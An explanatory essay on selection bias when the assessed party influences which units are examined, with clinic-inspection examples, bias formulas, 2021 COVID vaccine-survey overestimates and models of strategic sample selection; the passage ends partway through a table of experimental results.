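# Sample Selection When the Measured Party Helps Choose the Sample

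## What it means for the measured party to help choose the sample

Surveys, audits, inspections and tests usually examine part of something to judge the whole. An accreditation body visits some wards of a hospital, a research team tries a job-training scheme in some towns, and a laboratory runs an AI model on some tasks. The assessor (whoever carries out the examination) often needs the cooperation of the measured party, meaning the organisation, person or system whose performance is in question. This gives the measured party a say in what the assessor sees. If its choices are related to how good the sites, people, days or tasks are, the sample misrepresents the whole, even when every observation is accurate.

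The situation is common. Olsen, Orr and colleagues (2013) noted in *External Validity in Policy Evaluations that Choose Sites Purposively* that most evaluations of social programmes choose their sites non-randomly, and that these sites may not resemble the places the programme is meant for.

### An inspector and 200 clinics

Suppose a health authority runs 200 clinics, and an inspector must report what share of them keep basic drugs in stock and a nurse on duty. On an ordinary day, 120 of the 200, or 60%, would pass. The inspector has money for only 20 visits and asks the authority to propose which clinics to visit. Eighteen of the 20 pass, and the inspector reports 90%.

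The 200 clinics are the target population, meaning all the units about which the inspector wants a conclusion. The sampling frame is the list from which the inspector draws the sample. AAPOR (2023), the American association of survey researchers, advises readers of a survey to check whether the frame includes all or nearly all of the target population. If the authority's register omits ten outreach posts that open two days a week, no draw from the register can include them, even a fair one. A nominated sample, one that the measured party has proposed, supplied or approved, makes this worse because the effective frame shrinks to the units the authority considered when it wrote its list. Baker, Brick and colleagues (2013), in *Report of the AAPOR Task Force on Non-Probability Sampling*, preferred the term "exclusion bias" for such cases, since most of the target population may have no chance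 of being selected.

A unit's inclusion probability is its chance of ending up in the sample. If the inspector had drawn 20 clinics by lot from a complete register, every clinic would have had a 10% chance. Such a draw yields 12 passes on average, and about three draws in four yield between 10 and 14. The errors fall in both directions and shrink as the number of visits increases. The authority's list included 18 of the 120 passing clinics (15%) and two of the 80 failing ones (2.5%), a sixfold difference in the rate of inclusion. Selection bias is the error that arises when inclusion is related to the quantity being measured, and here it is 30 percentage points. Its size depends on how strongly inclusion is correlated with quality, how much the clinics differ in quality, and how many of them go unvisited.

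Visiting more clinics does not reduce bias if the authority keeps choosing them the same way. If it proposes 40 clinics and 36 pass, the measured pass rate is still 90%. Baker and colleagues made the general point, in discussing pooled opinion polls, that a larger sample reduces random error but not bias. They also explained that researchers set the inclusion probabilities in a probability sample and can correct for them, whereas in a volunteer sample the volunteers determine these probabilities and the researchers do not know them. OPRE (2024), a US federal research office, calls the probabilities for volunteer samples unknowable.

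### Four ways to influence the sample

The authority can shape the list without writing it, by refusing visits, removing clinics after the draw, or deciding when and how the visits take place.

The measured party can change the sample by declining to take part. The inspector draws 20 clinics by lot, of which 12 would pass and eight would fail. Participation is voluntary, and five managers decline, four of them at failing clinics. The inspector then finds 11 passes in 15 visits, or 73%. According to Vaganay (2016), in *Cluster Sampling Bias in Government-Sponsored Evaluations*, sites in policy trials can almost always opt out. Some have to opt in. The UK Department for Work and Pensions, for example, often invited managers of its job-centre districts to bid to host a pilot. *The fiscal cost of weak governance*, a study of teacher absence in India, cites evidence that partner organisations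 are more willing to allow a rigorous evaluation where their programme is likely to succeed.

Nomination is the original case, the list of 20. The development researcher Robert Chambers collected many examples in his account of brief official visits to poor rural areas. His *Poverty Unperceived* (2006) repeats the economist J.K. Galbraith's story about Lyndon Johnson, who visited India as US vice-president in 1961. His hosts took him to a clean and progressive village near Agra, the same one, out of several hundred thousand, that they had shown President Eisenhower a year or two earlier. Johnson asked to see the next village along. After protests that it was not ready for him, he got his way and found a place apparently untouched by any of the improvements. Nomination can also happen within a single site. Staff at a watershed project near Hyderabad had standard two-hour and four-hour tours,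 which ran along flat ridges from which visitors could hardly see the erosion that the project's own earthworks had caused.

Exclusion happens after the draw and leaves less evidence. Here the authority accepts the random list but strikes out four clinics: one is awaiting repairs, two lie beyond a bad road, and one is about to merge with a neighbour. All four would have failed. The inspector substitutes nearby clinics, three of which pass, and reports 15 passes out of 20, or 75%, from what still looks like a complete random sample. The reasons for exclusion may be good. In 2003, when a serious form of malaria broke out in part of Gujarat, the organisers of village stays for World Bank staff and others moved the visitors to an unaffected area. Most people would have done the same, but it meant the visitors did not see the outbreak. Chambers also thought security was sometimes a convenient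 excuse. He believed hosts had used it to keep him from staying overnight in villages when their real concern was the trouble involved.

An inspection measures a clinic on a particular day, so the target population is 50,000 clinic-days (200 clinics on, say, 250 opening days each). If the authority accepts the random list of clinics but offers only dates in the week after the monthly drug delivery, five clinics that would fail on an ordinary day will have full shelves, and 17 of the 20 will pass instead of 12. The bias comes from the choice of days, since the clinics were still chosen at random. Chambers described a seasonal version of this bias. Officials and researchers travel mostly in the dry season, after the harvest, when food is plentiful and disease is falling. They travel less in the rains, when hunger, infection and debt are at their worst and many roads are impassable.

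A day can also become unusual because an assessor is present. Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, reported on a study of 1.7 million patients at 1,984 US hospitals, in which 7.03% of those admitted during accreditation inspections died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in other weeks. The difference was largest in major teaching hospitals, where the rate fell from 6.41% to 5.93% (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017, *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys*). The inspections came without warning, so the hospitals had not picked the weeks. The figures suggest that staff worked differently while inspectors were in the building, which is a separate effect from choosing the date, and a host who does choose the date can benefit from both.

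### Why intent is not needed

An official at the health authority might have one afternoon to draw up the list of 20 clinics. For convenience, she calls the managers she knows and lists the clinics of those who answer, but a clinic where someone answers the phone is probably also one where someone orders the drugs on time. She adds the newly refurbished clinic because the authority is proud of it, and leaves out two that are short of nurses because an inspection would take up a morning they cannot spare. She has not lied, and she has been considerate to her staff, but her list will still make the authority look better than it is.

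Sites' readiness to take part affects the sample in a similar way. In *Monitoring and managing metabolic effects of antipsychotics*, a trial in US veterans' health facilities, the researchers systematically chose 12 sites to reflect the diversity of the system. Contacts at three of them then said that their site could not take part, for reasons such as the departure of the leader who had agreed to it. Although nobody was hiding anything, sites that keep their leaders may well differ from sites that lose them, and the final sample leans towards stable sites.

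People who know a place well can also be honestly mistaken about what is typical there. Chambers reports that in western Kenya, junior agricultural and home-economics staff each surveyed a random sample of 100 households in the area where they worked. Afterwards they all considered the sample unfair to the more progressive and better-educated households. One complained that his sample included only one exotic-breed cow, but the area had one such cow for every 200 households, so his sample had twice the area's rate. A colleague, who had twice burst into tears at the poverty she found, said these people did not come to her meetings. If asked to nominate 100 representative households, these workers would have chosen a richer group and believed it was representative.

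An assessor's own staff can also bias a sample. For the 1948 US presidential election, the leading pollsters used quota sampling, which let interviewers choose respondents within set categories. Baker and colleagues recount that the interviewers chose somewhat more educated and better-off people, which tilted the sample against Harry Truman, who won.

### Which way the bias runs

An authority that wants money for repairs may propose the clinics with leaking roofs. A struggling manager may volunteer for inspection because a bad report could bring help. If six of the 20 clinics pass under those conditions, the inspector reports 30%, which understates the authority's pass rate by as much as the flattering list overstated it. Chambers, who wrote about the neglect of the poorest, conceded that some visits make conditions look worse than they are, because doctors meet the sick, nutritionists seek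 out the malnourished, and a daytime visitor in the farming season finds the old and the very young at home while the able-bodied are in the fields.

The direction of the bias also depends on what the inspector wants to know. A list of the best clinics exaggerates the average standard, but it may understate how much a new training course improves a clinic, because the best clinics have the least room to improve.

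A measured party's influence over the sample does not by itself show that the result favours it. Vaganay's theory was that evaluators tend to pick sites that enhance the measured effect, since disappointing results are politically and financially damaging. He tested it on 68 employment pilots commissioned in England between 1997 and 2010, across 40 job-centre districts. Managers could bid for pilots, and some districts were included far more often than others. Birmingham and Solihull appeared 26 times, Hampshire and the Isle of Wight five. Districts with more benefit claimants came up more often, as did northern ones, but districts with a better record of moving claimants into work did not. The evidence is limited, because his main performance measure partly reflects the local economy and the better one covered only a few years.

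### Faults with similar symptoms

In ordinary non-response, an inspector hands out a questionnaire in the waiting room and some patients choose not to fill it in. This can do serious harm. The *Literary Digest*, an American magazine, sent out 10 million straw-poll ballots in 1936, got 2.3 million back, and predicted the wrong president. But *Selection bias and subject refusal in a cluster-randomized controlled trial* reports a minimal effect. Apart from gender, the trial's two arms did not differ significantly, either among patients who enrolled or among those who declined. Patients decide separately, and mostly without knowing what the survey will find. A health authority that withholds a clinic removes all of its patients at once, and often has a fair idea of how the clinic would have scored.

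The difference matters for the usual correction, which is to give extra weight to the kinds of people who are missing. Baker and colleagues explain that this works only if, within each group, say women over 60 in one region, those who took part have the same spread of answers as those who did not. That may be roughly true of patients in a hurry, but it is hard to believe of a party that made its choice with the results in view. Researchers have also studied the problem less at this level. *Optimized Probability Sampling of Study Sites to Improve Generalizability* observes that in clinical trials, the selection of patients gets far more attention than the selection of sites.

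False reporting is a different fault. Bit by Bit's *The total survey error framework* divides survey error into problems of representation (whom the researcher talks to) and problems of measurement (what the researcher learns from them). An inspector who draws 20 of 200 clinics by lot but reads forged stock records has a measurement problem. If the clinics were nominated instead, the inspector may have a representation problem, because 20 accurate readings can still misrepresent all 200. An independent recount at the same 20 clinics would expose forged records, but it would only confirm accurate readings from nominated clinics, because the error lies in the 180 that nobody visited.

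In AI evaluation, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. If a developer trains a model on those tasks, the model can score well on them without being equally good at the work they represent. Similarly, an authority that learns which 12 drugs are on the inspector's checklist could stock those 12 everywhere and let the rest run out. All 200 clinics would then pass, so a sample drawn by lot would be as misleading as a nominated list. The inspector would need a new checklist rather than a new sample. A developer that does not train on the test tasks, but publishes only the benchmarks on which its model does well, is choosing the sample.

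### When a nominated sample is harmless

If inclusion in the sample is unrelated to the outcome, it does not matter who chose the sample. An authority that proposes the first 20 clinics in alphabetical order has almost certainly introduced no bias. In programme evaluation, the equivalent condition is that the programme has the same effect everywhere. Vaganay notes that unrepresentative sites do not distort the estimate in that case. The condition can hold for one question and fail for another. Twenty clinics along the main road might give a fair idea of the nurses' average age but a poor one of how often the drugs run out.

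It is hard to know whether the condition holds. Psychologists have long defended experiments on student volunteers by arguing that basic processes such as memory and perception vary little between people, but Baker and colleagues point to evidence that this defence has been overused. A sample can also resemble the population on some characteristics and differ on others. Baker and colleagues cite the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who in 1934 discussed an Italian sample chosen to match the whole country on seven characteristics. It matched on those seven but often agreed poorly on others. Likewise, the authority's 20 clinics could have the same average size, staffing and distance from town as the other 180 and still be better run.

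A nominated sample is also harmless when the claim covers only the units examined. If the inspector's job is to license those 20 clinics, there is no wider population to misjudge. The statement that 18 of the 20 clinics visited passed is true however they were chosen, and it shows that clinics under this authority can meet the standard. Similarly, an efficacy trial in medicine tests whether a treatment can work under ideal conditions, so its designers may deliberately choose favourable ones. The selection does matter if the inspector reports that ninety per cent of clinics pass, because that claim covers all 200.

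## How far a chosen sample can miss the true figure

The pass rate among the 20 nominated clinics was 30 percentage points higher than the authority's true pass rate. Anyone who knew every clinic's inclusion probability could have predicted that error before the first visit. An inspector never knows those probabilities, but the formula that links them to the error still shows what the error depends on and how large it can get.

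### The bias as a covariance

Suppose a target population has N units, such as clinics or tasks. Unit i has an inclusion probability πᵢ and an outcome Yᵢ, which could be a score, or simply 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The expected size of the sample is the sum of the probabilities. The outcomes in the sample add up, on average, to the sum of πᵢYᵢ, because each unit contributes its outcome only when it gets in. Dividing the second sum by the first gives the expected sample mean:

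expected sample mean = ΣπᵢYᵢ ÷ Σπᵢ = mean(πY) ÷ mean(π)

The version on the right divides both sums by N, so that they become averages over the whole population. The true figure is mean(Y), and subtracting it leaves the bias:

bias = [mean(πY) − mean(π) × mean(Y)] ÷ mean(π) = Cov(π, Y) ÷ mean(π)

The expression in square brackets is the covariance of inclusion probability and outcome. It is positive when better units tend to have a higher chance of inclusion, negative when worse units do, and zero when probability and outcome are unrelated. Doubling every probability doubles both the numerator and the denominator of the fraction, so the bias does not change, which is why 40 clinics from the same authority were no better than 20. The formula is exact if the sample size is fixed in advance. Otherwise it is a close approximation unless the sample is small.

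A covariance is hard to picture, but it equals a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, which are easier to think about. Olsen and colleagues used this to split the bias into three factors. They treated a purposive choice of sites as if it were a random draw with unequal, unknown probabilities, and their outcome was the effect of a programme at each site:

bias = correlation(π, Y) × [SD(π) ÷ mean(π)] × SD(Y)

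The term in brackets is the coefficient of variation of the inclusion probabilities, which measures how unequal they are relative to their average.

Suppose a software system has attempted 1,000 tasks and passed 500, and the team that built it supplies records of some of them to an assessor. Each passed task has a 0.6 probability of being included, and each failed task 0.4. The assessor can expect 300 passes and 200 failures, a pass rate of 60% instead of 50%. The covariance formula gives the same bias. The mean inclusion probability is 0.5 and the mean of πY is 0.3, so the covariance is 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05, and dividing by 0.5 gives 0.10. In the three-factor version, the correlation is 1, the coefficient of variation is 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2, and the standard deviation of the outcome is 0.5, which multiply to 0.10.

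The correlation measures how closely a task's chance of selection follows its result. It is 1 here because the result alone determines the chance. A team that had to guess which tasks its system would pass would introduce less bias. If it guessed right three times in four and gave the 0.6 chance to the tasks it expected the system to pass, the correlation would fall to 0.5 and the sample would show 55%.

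The coefficient of variation measures how strongly the team favours some tasks over others. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 it rises to 0.8, and the sample shows 90%. The standard deviation of the outcome describes how much the team can gain by choosing the tasks. If the outcome were a score out of 100 with a standard deviation of 5, a coefficient of variation of 0.2 could move the average by at most one point.

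For pass-or-fail outcomes, selection multiplies the odds of a pass (passes per failure) by the ratio of a pass's inclusion probability to a failure's. In the task example the ratio is 1.5, so even odds become 1.5 to 1, or a 60% pass rate. Among the clinics the true odds were 1.5 to 1 and the ratio was six, so the odds in the sample were 9 to 1, which is the 90% pass rate the inspector reported.

| True pass rate | Passes 1.5 times as likely to get in | Twice as likely | Six times as likely |
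|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 18% | 40% |
| 50% | 60% | 67% | 86% |
| 90% | 93% | 95% | 98% |

In the bottom row, the success rate rises only slightly because a good performer has little room to look better, but the failure rate falls sharply. With a ratio of six, a true failure rate of 10% shows up as just under 2%.

### An identity for the sample actually obtained

Inclusion probabilities are sometimes an awkward idea. A clinic manager who would refuse every inspector has no "chance" of taking part in any ordinary sense. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, worked instead from the units that did end up in the sample:

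error = ρ × √((1 − f) ÷ f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population in the sample, and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome. Meng calls ρ the data defect correlation. It is the correlation, across the population, between the outcome and a variable that is 1 for units in the sample and 0 for the rest.

The derivation is the same as before, with ones and zeros replacing the probabilities. The error is the covariance of the outcome with these ones and zeros, divided by f. A variable that is 1 for a share f of the units and 0 for the rest has a standard deviation of √(f(1 − f)), and dividing that by f gives the middle term, √((1 − f)/f). Meng stresses that this is pure algebra and holds for any sample, random or not, as long as the recorded values are true.

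In the task example, the sample holds 500 of the 1,000 tasks, with 300 passes and 200 failures, so f is 0.5, the square root is 1 and σ is 0.5. The covariance is 0.05 as before, and dividing it by the product of the two standard deviations (0.5 each) gives ρ = 0.2. The error is 0.2 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.10.

The correlation was 1 in one formula and is 0.2 in the other because the first uses each task's chance of inclusion and the second uses whether the task was included. A task's result fully determined its chance of inclusion but only loosely determined whether it got in, since luck left out 200 passed tasks and let in 200 failed ones. Luck also produces some correlation in a random draw, but for a population of 1,000 the typical size of ρ is only about 0.03.

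The identity also leads to a blunt measure of what a chosen sample is worth. A random sample of n units typically misses the true mean by about σ ÷ √n. The random sample that would typically miss by as much as the chosen one does therefore has this size:

effective sample size ≈ (σ ÷ error)² = f ÷ (1 − f) × 1 ÷ ρ²

For the tasks this is (0.5 ÷ 0.1)² = 25. With 500 records, the assessor knows the overall pass rate about as accurately as someone who drew 25 tasks by lot. For the clinics the error was 0.30 and σ is 0.49, so the 20 visits gave a less accurate estimate than three random visits typically would. Even these comparisons slightly overstate the value of a chosen sample. Averaging in a second random draw of 25 would help because it might well miss in the other direction, but a second batch of records from the same team would miss in the same direction again.

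### Why more data does not help

The standard 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the sample mean, and the standard error shrinks as the sample grows. Suppose the team keeps choosing the same way as the pool of tasks grows, and half the tasks are still passes.

| Tasks attempted | Records supplied | Pass rate shown | Usual 95% interval | Effective sample size |
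|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 60% | 55.7% to 64.3% | about 25 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 60% | 58.6% to 61.4% | about 25 |
| 100,000 | 50,000 | 60% | 59.6% to 60.4% | about 25 |

None of the intervals contains the true figure of 50%. That figure lies between four and five standard errors from the centre of the interval with 500 records, and about 46 with 50,000. The intervals account only for random sampling error, so an assessor with 50,000 records would reject the true figure with far more confidence than one with 500. In Meng's words, "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves". A post on a Columbia University statistics blog, *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), attributes the problem to error bars that show only sampling error when they should show total error.

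Collecting more records from the original 1,000 tasks does not help either, so long as passed tasks remain 1.5 times as likely to be included. A sample of 100 chosen this way has an effective size of 25, and so does a sample of 500. Even if the team handed over 833 records, made up of all 500 passes and 333 of the failures, the assessor would still see a 60% pass rate. The bias has to shrink only beyond that point, because the team has no passes left to add.

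ρ rises from 0.07 to 0.2 to 0.45 across those samples of 100, 500 and 833, although the favouritism is the same. A small ρ therefore does not rule out strong favouritism when the sample is a small part of the population. Meng shows that if only 1% of a population responds and half of the whole population would answer yes, ρ cannot exceed about 0.1 even when every respondent answers yes.

Meng's main example is the 2016 US presidential election. From a large academic survey of voters, he estimated a ρ of about −0.005 for stated support for Donald Trump, meaning that Trump's supporters were very slightly less likely to be recorded as such. With that ρ, a sample of 1% of all eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400. Meng reports that audiences commonly find such reductions too extreme to believe. He replies that the surprising thing is how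 well random sampling works, since it keeps ρ close to zero without anyone having to know what the outcome is related to.

By the same arithmetic, improving how the sample is selected so that ρ falls by a fifth raises the effective sample size by more than half. Nobody can calculate ρ from the sample alone, because every unit in it has an inclusion value of 1, and a correlation can't be calculated with a variable that doesn't vary. An assessor needs the true figure from another source, or has to use bounds for the missing units.

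### Three surveys of vaccine uptake

For a few months in 2021, survey estimates of COVID-19 vaccine uptake in the US could be checked against something close to the true figure, because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was counting first doses. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared the CDC's count from January to May with three surveys that asked adults whether they had had a dose. Facebook ran one with the Delphi research group at Carnegie Mellon University, the Census Bureau ran another, called the Household Pulse, and the news site Axios and the polling company Ipsos ran the smallest.

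The organisers decided whom to invite, and the people invited decided whether to answer, so nobody whose performance was at stake picked these samples. In Oxford Sparks' *Key surveys overestimate COVID-19 vaccination rates in the USA*, the study's team comments that even random samples can have a lot of bias because of who is willing or able to respond. The case is evidence of how selection can distort a figure, but not of how organisations behave when they choose the sample.

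| Survey | Typical number of responses | Overstatement in mid-May 2021 | Range if the CDC's count was off by 5% | Random sample that would typically miss by as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points | 14 to 20 | at most 9 |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a round | 14 points | 11 to 17 | at most 13 |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 a round | 4.2 points | 1 to 7 | at most about 140 |

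The last column is calculated as (σ ÷ error)², with σ set to 0.5, its highest possible value for a yes-or-no question. Bradley and colleagues, who also accounted for the surveys' weights, put the effective size of the Delphi–Facebook survey below 10 in April, a loss of more than 99.99%. For the Household Pulse, the loss was over 99% by May. The figure for Axios–Ipsos is the least certain, because with 1,000 respondents, chance accounts for a fair part of any single error. The Axios–Ipsos 95% intervals contained the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 rounds. The Household Pulse's intervals missed it in almost every round, and Delphi–Facebook's were too narrow to see on the study's chart.

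Part of the error came from the sampling frames. Delphi–Facebook could reach only active Facebook users, and the Household Pulse could reach only the roughly 81% of households for which the Census Bureau had a mobile number or an email address. Ipsos recruited its panel by post and gave tablets and internet access to members who had none. The error also depended on who answered. In late March, people without a four-year degree made up 69% of adults but only about 55% of Delphi–Facebook's raw sample, and they were less likely to have had the vaccine. Delphi–Facebook did not weight its results by education or race.

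Better weights would have helped, though apparently not enough. The Household Pulse weighted by education and race and still overstated uptake by more than ten points in late May. When Bradley and colleagues reweighted one Axios–Ipsos round using only Delphi–Facebook's weighting variables, age and gender, its overstatement grew from one point to two. Delphi–Facebook was off by 11 points at the time, so most of the difference between the two surveys must have arisen before weighting.

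The researchers calculated ρ from the total error, so it includes wrong answers and the effects of question wording as well as selection bias. Axios–Ipsos also worded its question differently from the others. Small surveys can also be inaccurate. Two of three other small-to-medium online surveys that the researchers checked missed the CDC's figure too.

In *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to an earlier version of the study, the team behind the Facebook survey accepted that their survey overstated uptake and that size does not guarantee accuracy. But they argued that no single number can summarise how suitable a survey is for every purpose, and that a poor ρ for the national level is weak evidence of how well a survey tracks trends. The point is reasonable in general, and an assessor might hope it also holds for a nominated sample, since a bias that stayed constant would cancel out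 when comparing this year with last year.

Constant favouritism does not produce a constant bias. Suppose vaccinated people are always 1.5 times as likely to answer. When true uptake is 5% the survey shows 7%, at 50% it shows 60%, and at 80% it shows 86%. The survey overstates the rise from 5% to 50% and understates the rise from 50% to 80%, even though nobody's willingness to respond has changed. Bradley and colleagues note that ρ can likewise grow while people's response habits stay the same. In their data the errors grew from a few points in January to the May figures, so both large surveys overstated the speed of the vaccination campaign as well as its level. Comparisons between states were eventually more accurate. The rank correlation between Delphi–Facebook's ordering of the states and the CDC's rose from 0.31 in March to 0.78 in May.

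Later studies found similar errors in other countries. In India, *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compared the international arm of the Facebook survey with a smaller poll by the firm CVoter between May and September 2021, using the government's vaccination records as the benchmark. The larger survey, with a median of 25,000 respondents, had an average error of 37%, and the smaller one, with 2,700, had an average error of 14%. In Germany, *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* checked 34 surveys of adults under 60 and found estimates ranging from 10.7 points too low to 17.8 points too high, with a median error of 9.8 points in either direction. Most of the clear errors were overstatements. But seven of the eight surveys whose fieldwork began before July 2021 understated uptake, so a correction based on those early surveys would have made most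 of the later ones less accurate.

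## What can be learned from a sample known to be chosen favourably

Nobody knew the exact rule by which people ended up in the vaccine surveys, but an assessor sometimes does know the selection rule. For example, if an exam lets every candidate skip the questions they like least, the examiner knows exactly how each candidate chose the sample.

Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, asked whether an examiner should put random questions to a candidate or let the candidate pick the best ones from a larger batch. In the French *agrégation*, a competition for teaching posts in schools and universities, for example, candidates draw two subjects at random and speak on whichever they prefer. First-year microeconomics students at Bocconi University in Milan answer four questions out of five, or two out of three. Candidates who choose look better than they are, but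 an examiner who expects this can mark more strictly. Depending on how luck is distributed, she may then learn more or less about their ability than she would from random questions.

### The best of a known batch

In the model, a candidate has ability θ, and their performance on each question is θ plus noise, which represents luck on that question. The batch of k questions is called the presample. The candidate foresees how well they would do on each question and answers the n on which they would do best. The examiner sees only those n answers, but she knows n, k and the distribution of the noise. She wants the grade to match the candidate's ability, while the candidate wants the highest possible grade.

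If better answers earn higher grades, candidates get the highest grade they can by handing in their n best. When they do that, better answers still indicate greater ability, so the examiner is right to reward them. Neither side has a reason to change its behaviour, so this is an equilibrium.

Suppose the examiner sees only the best of k answers. If a single answer scores below x with probability F(x), the best of k does so with probability F(x)ᵏ, because all k must score below x. This distribution sits higher than the original, but the examiner can correct for that by subtracting the average gain. Its shape also differs, and she benefits if the best of k varies less from one batch to the next than a single answer does.

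With normal noise, the best of several draws varies less than a single random draw. The best of ten draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 is on average 1.54 above the true mean, with a standard deviation of 0.59. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (Cook, 2022) gives the integral for calculating such averages. An examiner who knows there were ten questions can subtract 1.54 and will typically be off by 0.59, compared with 1 for a single random question. She would need about three random questions to do as well. If she saw all ten answers, her typical error would fall to 0.32.

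The gain is easier to see with a pass mark. Suppose weak candidates have ability 0 and strong ones have ability 1.

| What the examiner sees | What she assumes | Pass mark | Weak candidates who pass | Strong candidates who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random question | One random question | 0.5 | 31% | 69% |
| Best of ten | Best of ten | 1.80 | 31% | 91% |
| Best of ten | One random question | 0.5 | 97.5% | almost 100% |

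In the second row, the examiner has raised the pass mark until she admits as many weak candidates as before, and she turns away far fewer strong ones. In the third row, she has not noticed the selection, and the exam is nearly useless.

The example assumes that the questions are equally hard and that candidates predict their performance perfectly. Di Tillio and his co-authors also consider candidates who predict it only roughly, and find that the effect has the same direction, at least when the examiner sees one answer. But the effect is smaller. If the correlation between expected and actual performance is 0.5, the chosen answer lies 0.77 above the mean and its standard deviation is 0.91, so the examiner gains very little over a random question.

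### Why the shape of the noise matters

In general, whether a larger batch helps or harms the examiner depends on the reverse hazard rate of the noise, f(x)/F(x), where f is the density and F is the cumulative distribution function. This rate is the density at x among draws that do not exceed x, and it falls as x rises. If the percentage drop grows with each equal step in x, a larger batch helps the examiner. If the percentage drop shrinks and the noise has no upper limit, a larger batch harms her.

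With normal noise, moving from the mean to one standard deviation above it cuts the rate to 36% of its earlier value. The next step cuts it to 19%, and the one after that to 8%. Very high values become rare so quickly that the best answers from different batches are close together. Exponential noise has a longer upper tail. Starting one standard deviation above its lowest possible value, three successive steps cut the rate to 27%, 33% and 36%. The best of a batch may then be slightly or far better than the rest, and the examiner cannot tell which.

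The Gumbel distribution, which statisticians use for extremes such as the highest flood of the year, lies exactly between the two cases. Its rate falls by the same percentage at every step. The best of k draws has the same shape as a single draw, only shifted up. The table scales each distribution so that a single draw has a standard deviation of 1.

| Noise | Average gain from picking the best of ten | Standard deviation of the best of ten | Effect on an examiner who knows the rule |
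|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.54 | 0.59 | Helps |
| Logistic | 1.56 | 0.73 | Helps |
| Gumbel | 1.80 | 1.00 | None |
| Exponential | 1.93 | 1.24 | Harms |

Outside exams, an assessor seldom knows the upper tail of the distribution this well, because she would have to estimate it from ordinary results, few of which lie that far up.

The way the party selects also matters. Suppose it discards every case below a fixed standard and shows the assessor a random one from the rest. Di Tillio and colleagues prove that this kind of selection, called truncation, harms the assessor when the noise is normal, even though picking the maximum helps her. If the standard is 0, candidates with ability 0 show an average of 0.80 and those with ability 1 show 1.29, so the assessor sees a one-point gap in ability as about half a point. Picking the best of ten raises both averages by 1.54 and keeps the gap at one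 point.

The inspector with 200 clinics would have a different problem, because a clinic either passes or fails. If she believed that the authority knew its clinics perfectly and had sent her the best 20, two failures among them would mean that no other clinic passes. She would conclude that only 18 of the 200 pass, or 9%, when the true figure is 60%. The authority had drawn up its list from habit and convenience, so correcting for perfect selection would leave her further from the truth than the uncorrected 90%. If all 20 had passed, she could conclude from perfect selection only that at least 20 of the 200 do.

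### When the reader does not know how many draws there were

A reader who takes the best of ten for a random draw is wrong by 1.54 on average. If she doesn't know whether there were 1 or 100 draws, the shift could be either 0 or 2.51. If she considers the two equally likely and has no other information about θ, she does best to subtract half of 2.51 from the observed value, which leaves a typical error of 1.47. She would have done better with a single draw she knew to be random, or with the best of 100 if she knew the number of draws, because the best of 100 has a standard deviation of only 0.43.

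Milder doubt about the number of draws does less harm. If the only doubt is whether there was one draw or two, the typical error is 0.96, still slightly smaller than with a random draw. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2018), in the working version of their paper, get a similar result for an assessor who must accept or reject. When one draw and two are equally likely and the noise is normal, she still often does better than with random data, unless she already strongly favoured acceptance.

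An assessor who doesn't suspect that the sample was chosen favourably can still judge as well as she would from a random one, or better. If the candidate picks the better of two questions and the examiner keeps her pass mark at 0.5, weak candidates pass 52% of the time instead of 31%, and strong ones 90% instead of 69%. Both rates rise by 21 points, so an examiner who sees as many weak candidates as strong ones, and minds both kinds of mistake equally, makes no more mistakes overall. An examiner who had been failing too many strong candidates does better than before. These results don't hold for larger batches, because almost everyone passes when candidates can pick from ten questions.

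An assessor who expects selection will also underrate a party that didn't select. For example, a candidate who answers one random question will seem 1.54 worse than they are to an examiner who expects the best of ten. Unless candidates can prove that they didn't select, they all have a reason to do it. Di Tillio and colleagues compare this to a rat race. With Gumbel noise, the selecting party gains nothing on average, because the assessor discounts the result by exactly the right amount, but it still has to make the extra draws. In their example with normal noise, the party gains when the assessor leans towards rejection but loses when she leans towards acceptance, because better information then mostly helps her decide to reject.

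### Two bins in a Montreal laboratory

These results assume that assessors draw the right inference. Degan, Li and Xie (2019), in *Persuasion Bias in Science*, tested that assumption at CIRANO, a research centre in Montreal. They used a simpler model from a 2017 paper by Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen with the same main title. The model has two sites with two possible outcomes at each, so the experiment tests the strategic reasoning but not the results about normal and exponential noise.

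The experiment presented the problem as a game with two bins. Each bin held 50 balls of one colour, red or blue with equal chance, and a project was worth one point for every red ball in both bins. One player, the researcher, chose which bin to open. Another player, the evaluator, saw the colour of the balls in that bin and either approved the project or kept a fixed sum of 10, 40 or 70 points. The researcher earned 100 points for an approval and nothing otherwise.

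For the first 30 rounds the researcher chose blindly. For the next 30 he learned the colour of one bin before choosing. His best strategy was to open that bin if it was red and the other if it was blue. The evaluator then sees red three-quarters of the time instead of half, because blue appears only when both bins are blue. Red therefore indicates an average of 67 points, down from 75 under a blind choice, and blue indicates 0 points, down from 25.

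Eighteen pairs played in three sessions. In a fourth session, 18 evaluators faced a computer that always followed the best strategy. The human researchers seem to have found it easy to select favourably. They followed the best strategy in 83.9% of their choices, a third of them always followed it, and they showed no obvious learning over the 30 rounds.

The evaluators found their part harder. When approval cost 10 points, they should have rejected every project after a blue ball from a selecting researcher, yet they approved 43% of them. When approval cost 70 points, they should have rejected even after a red ball, since it was worth 67. They approved 46% of the time, barely less than the 51% under blind choice, when approving on red was correct. Evaluators who faced the computer adjusted more, from 65% to 46%.

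| Cost of approving | Approval rate, theory (blind → selected) | Approval rate, from players' choices (blind → selected) | Evaluator's average points (blind → selected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% → 75% | 75.9% → 75.5% | 46.2 → 48.2 |
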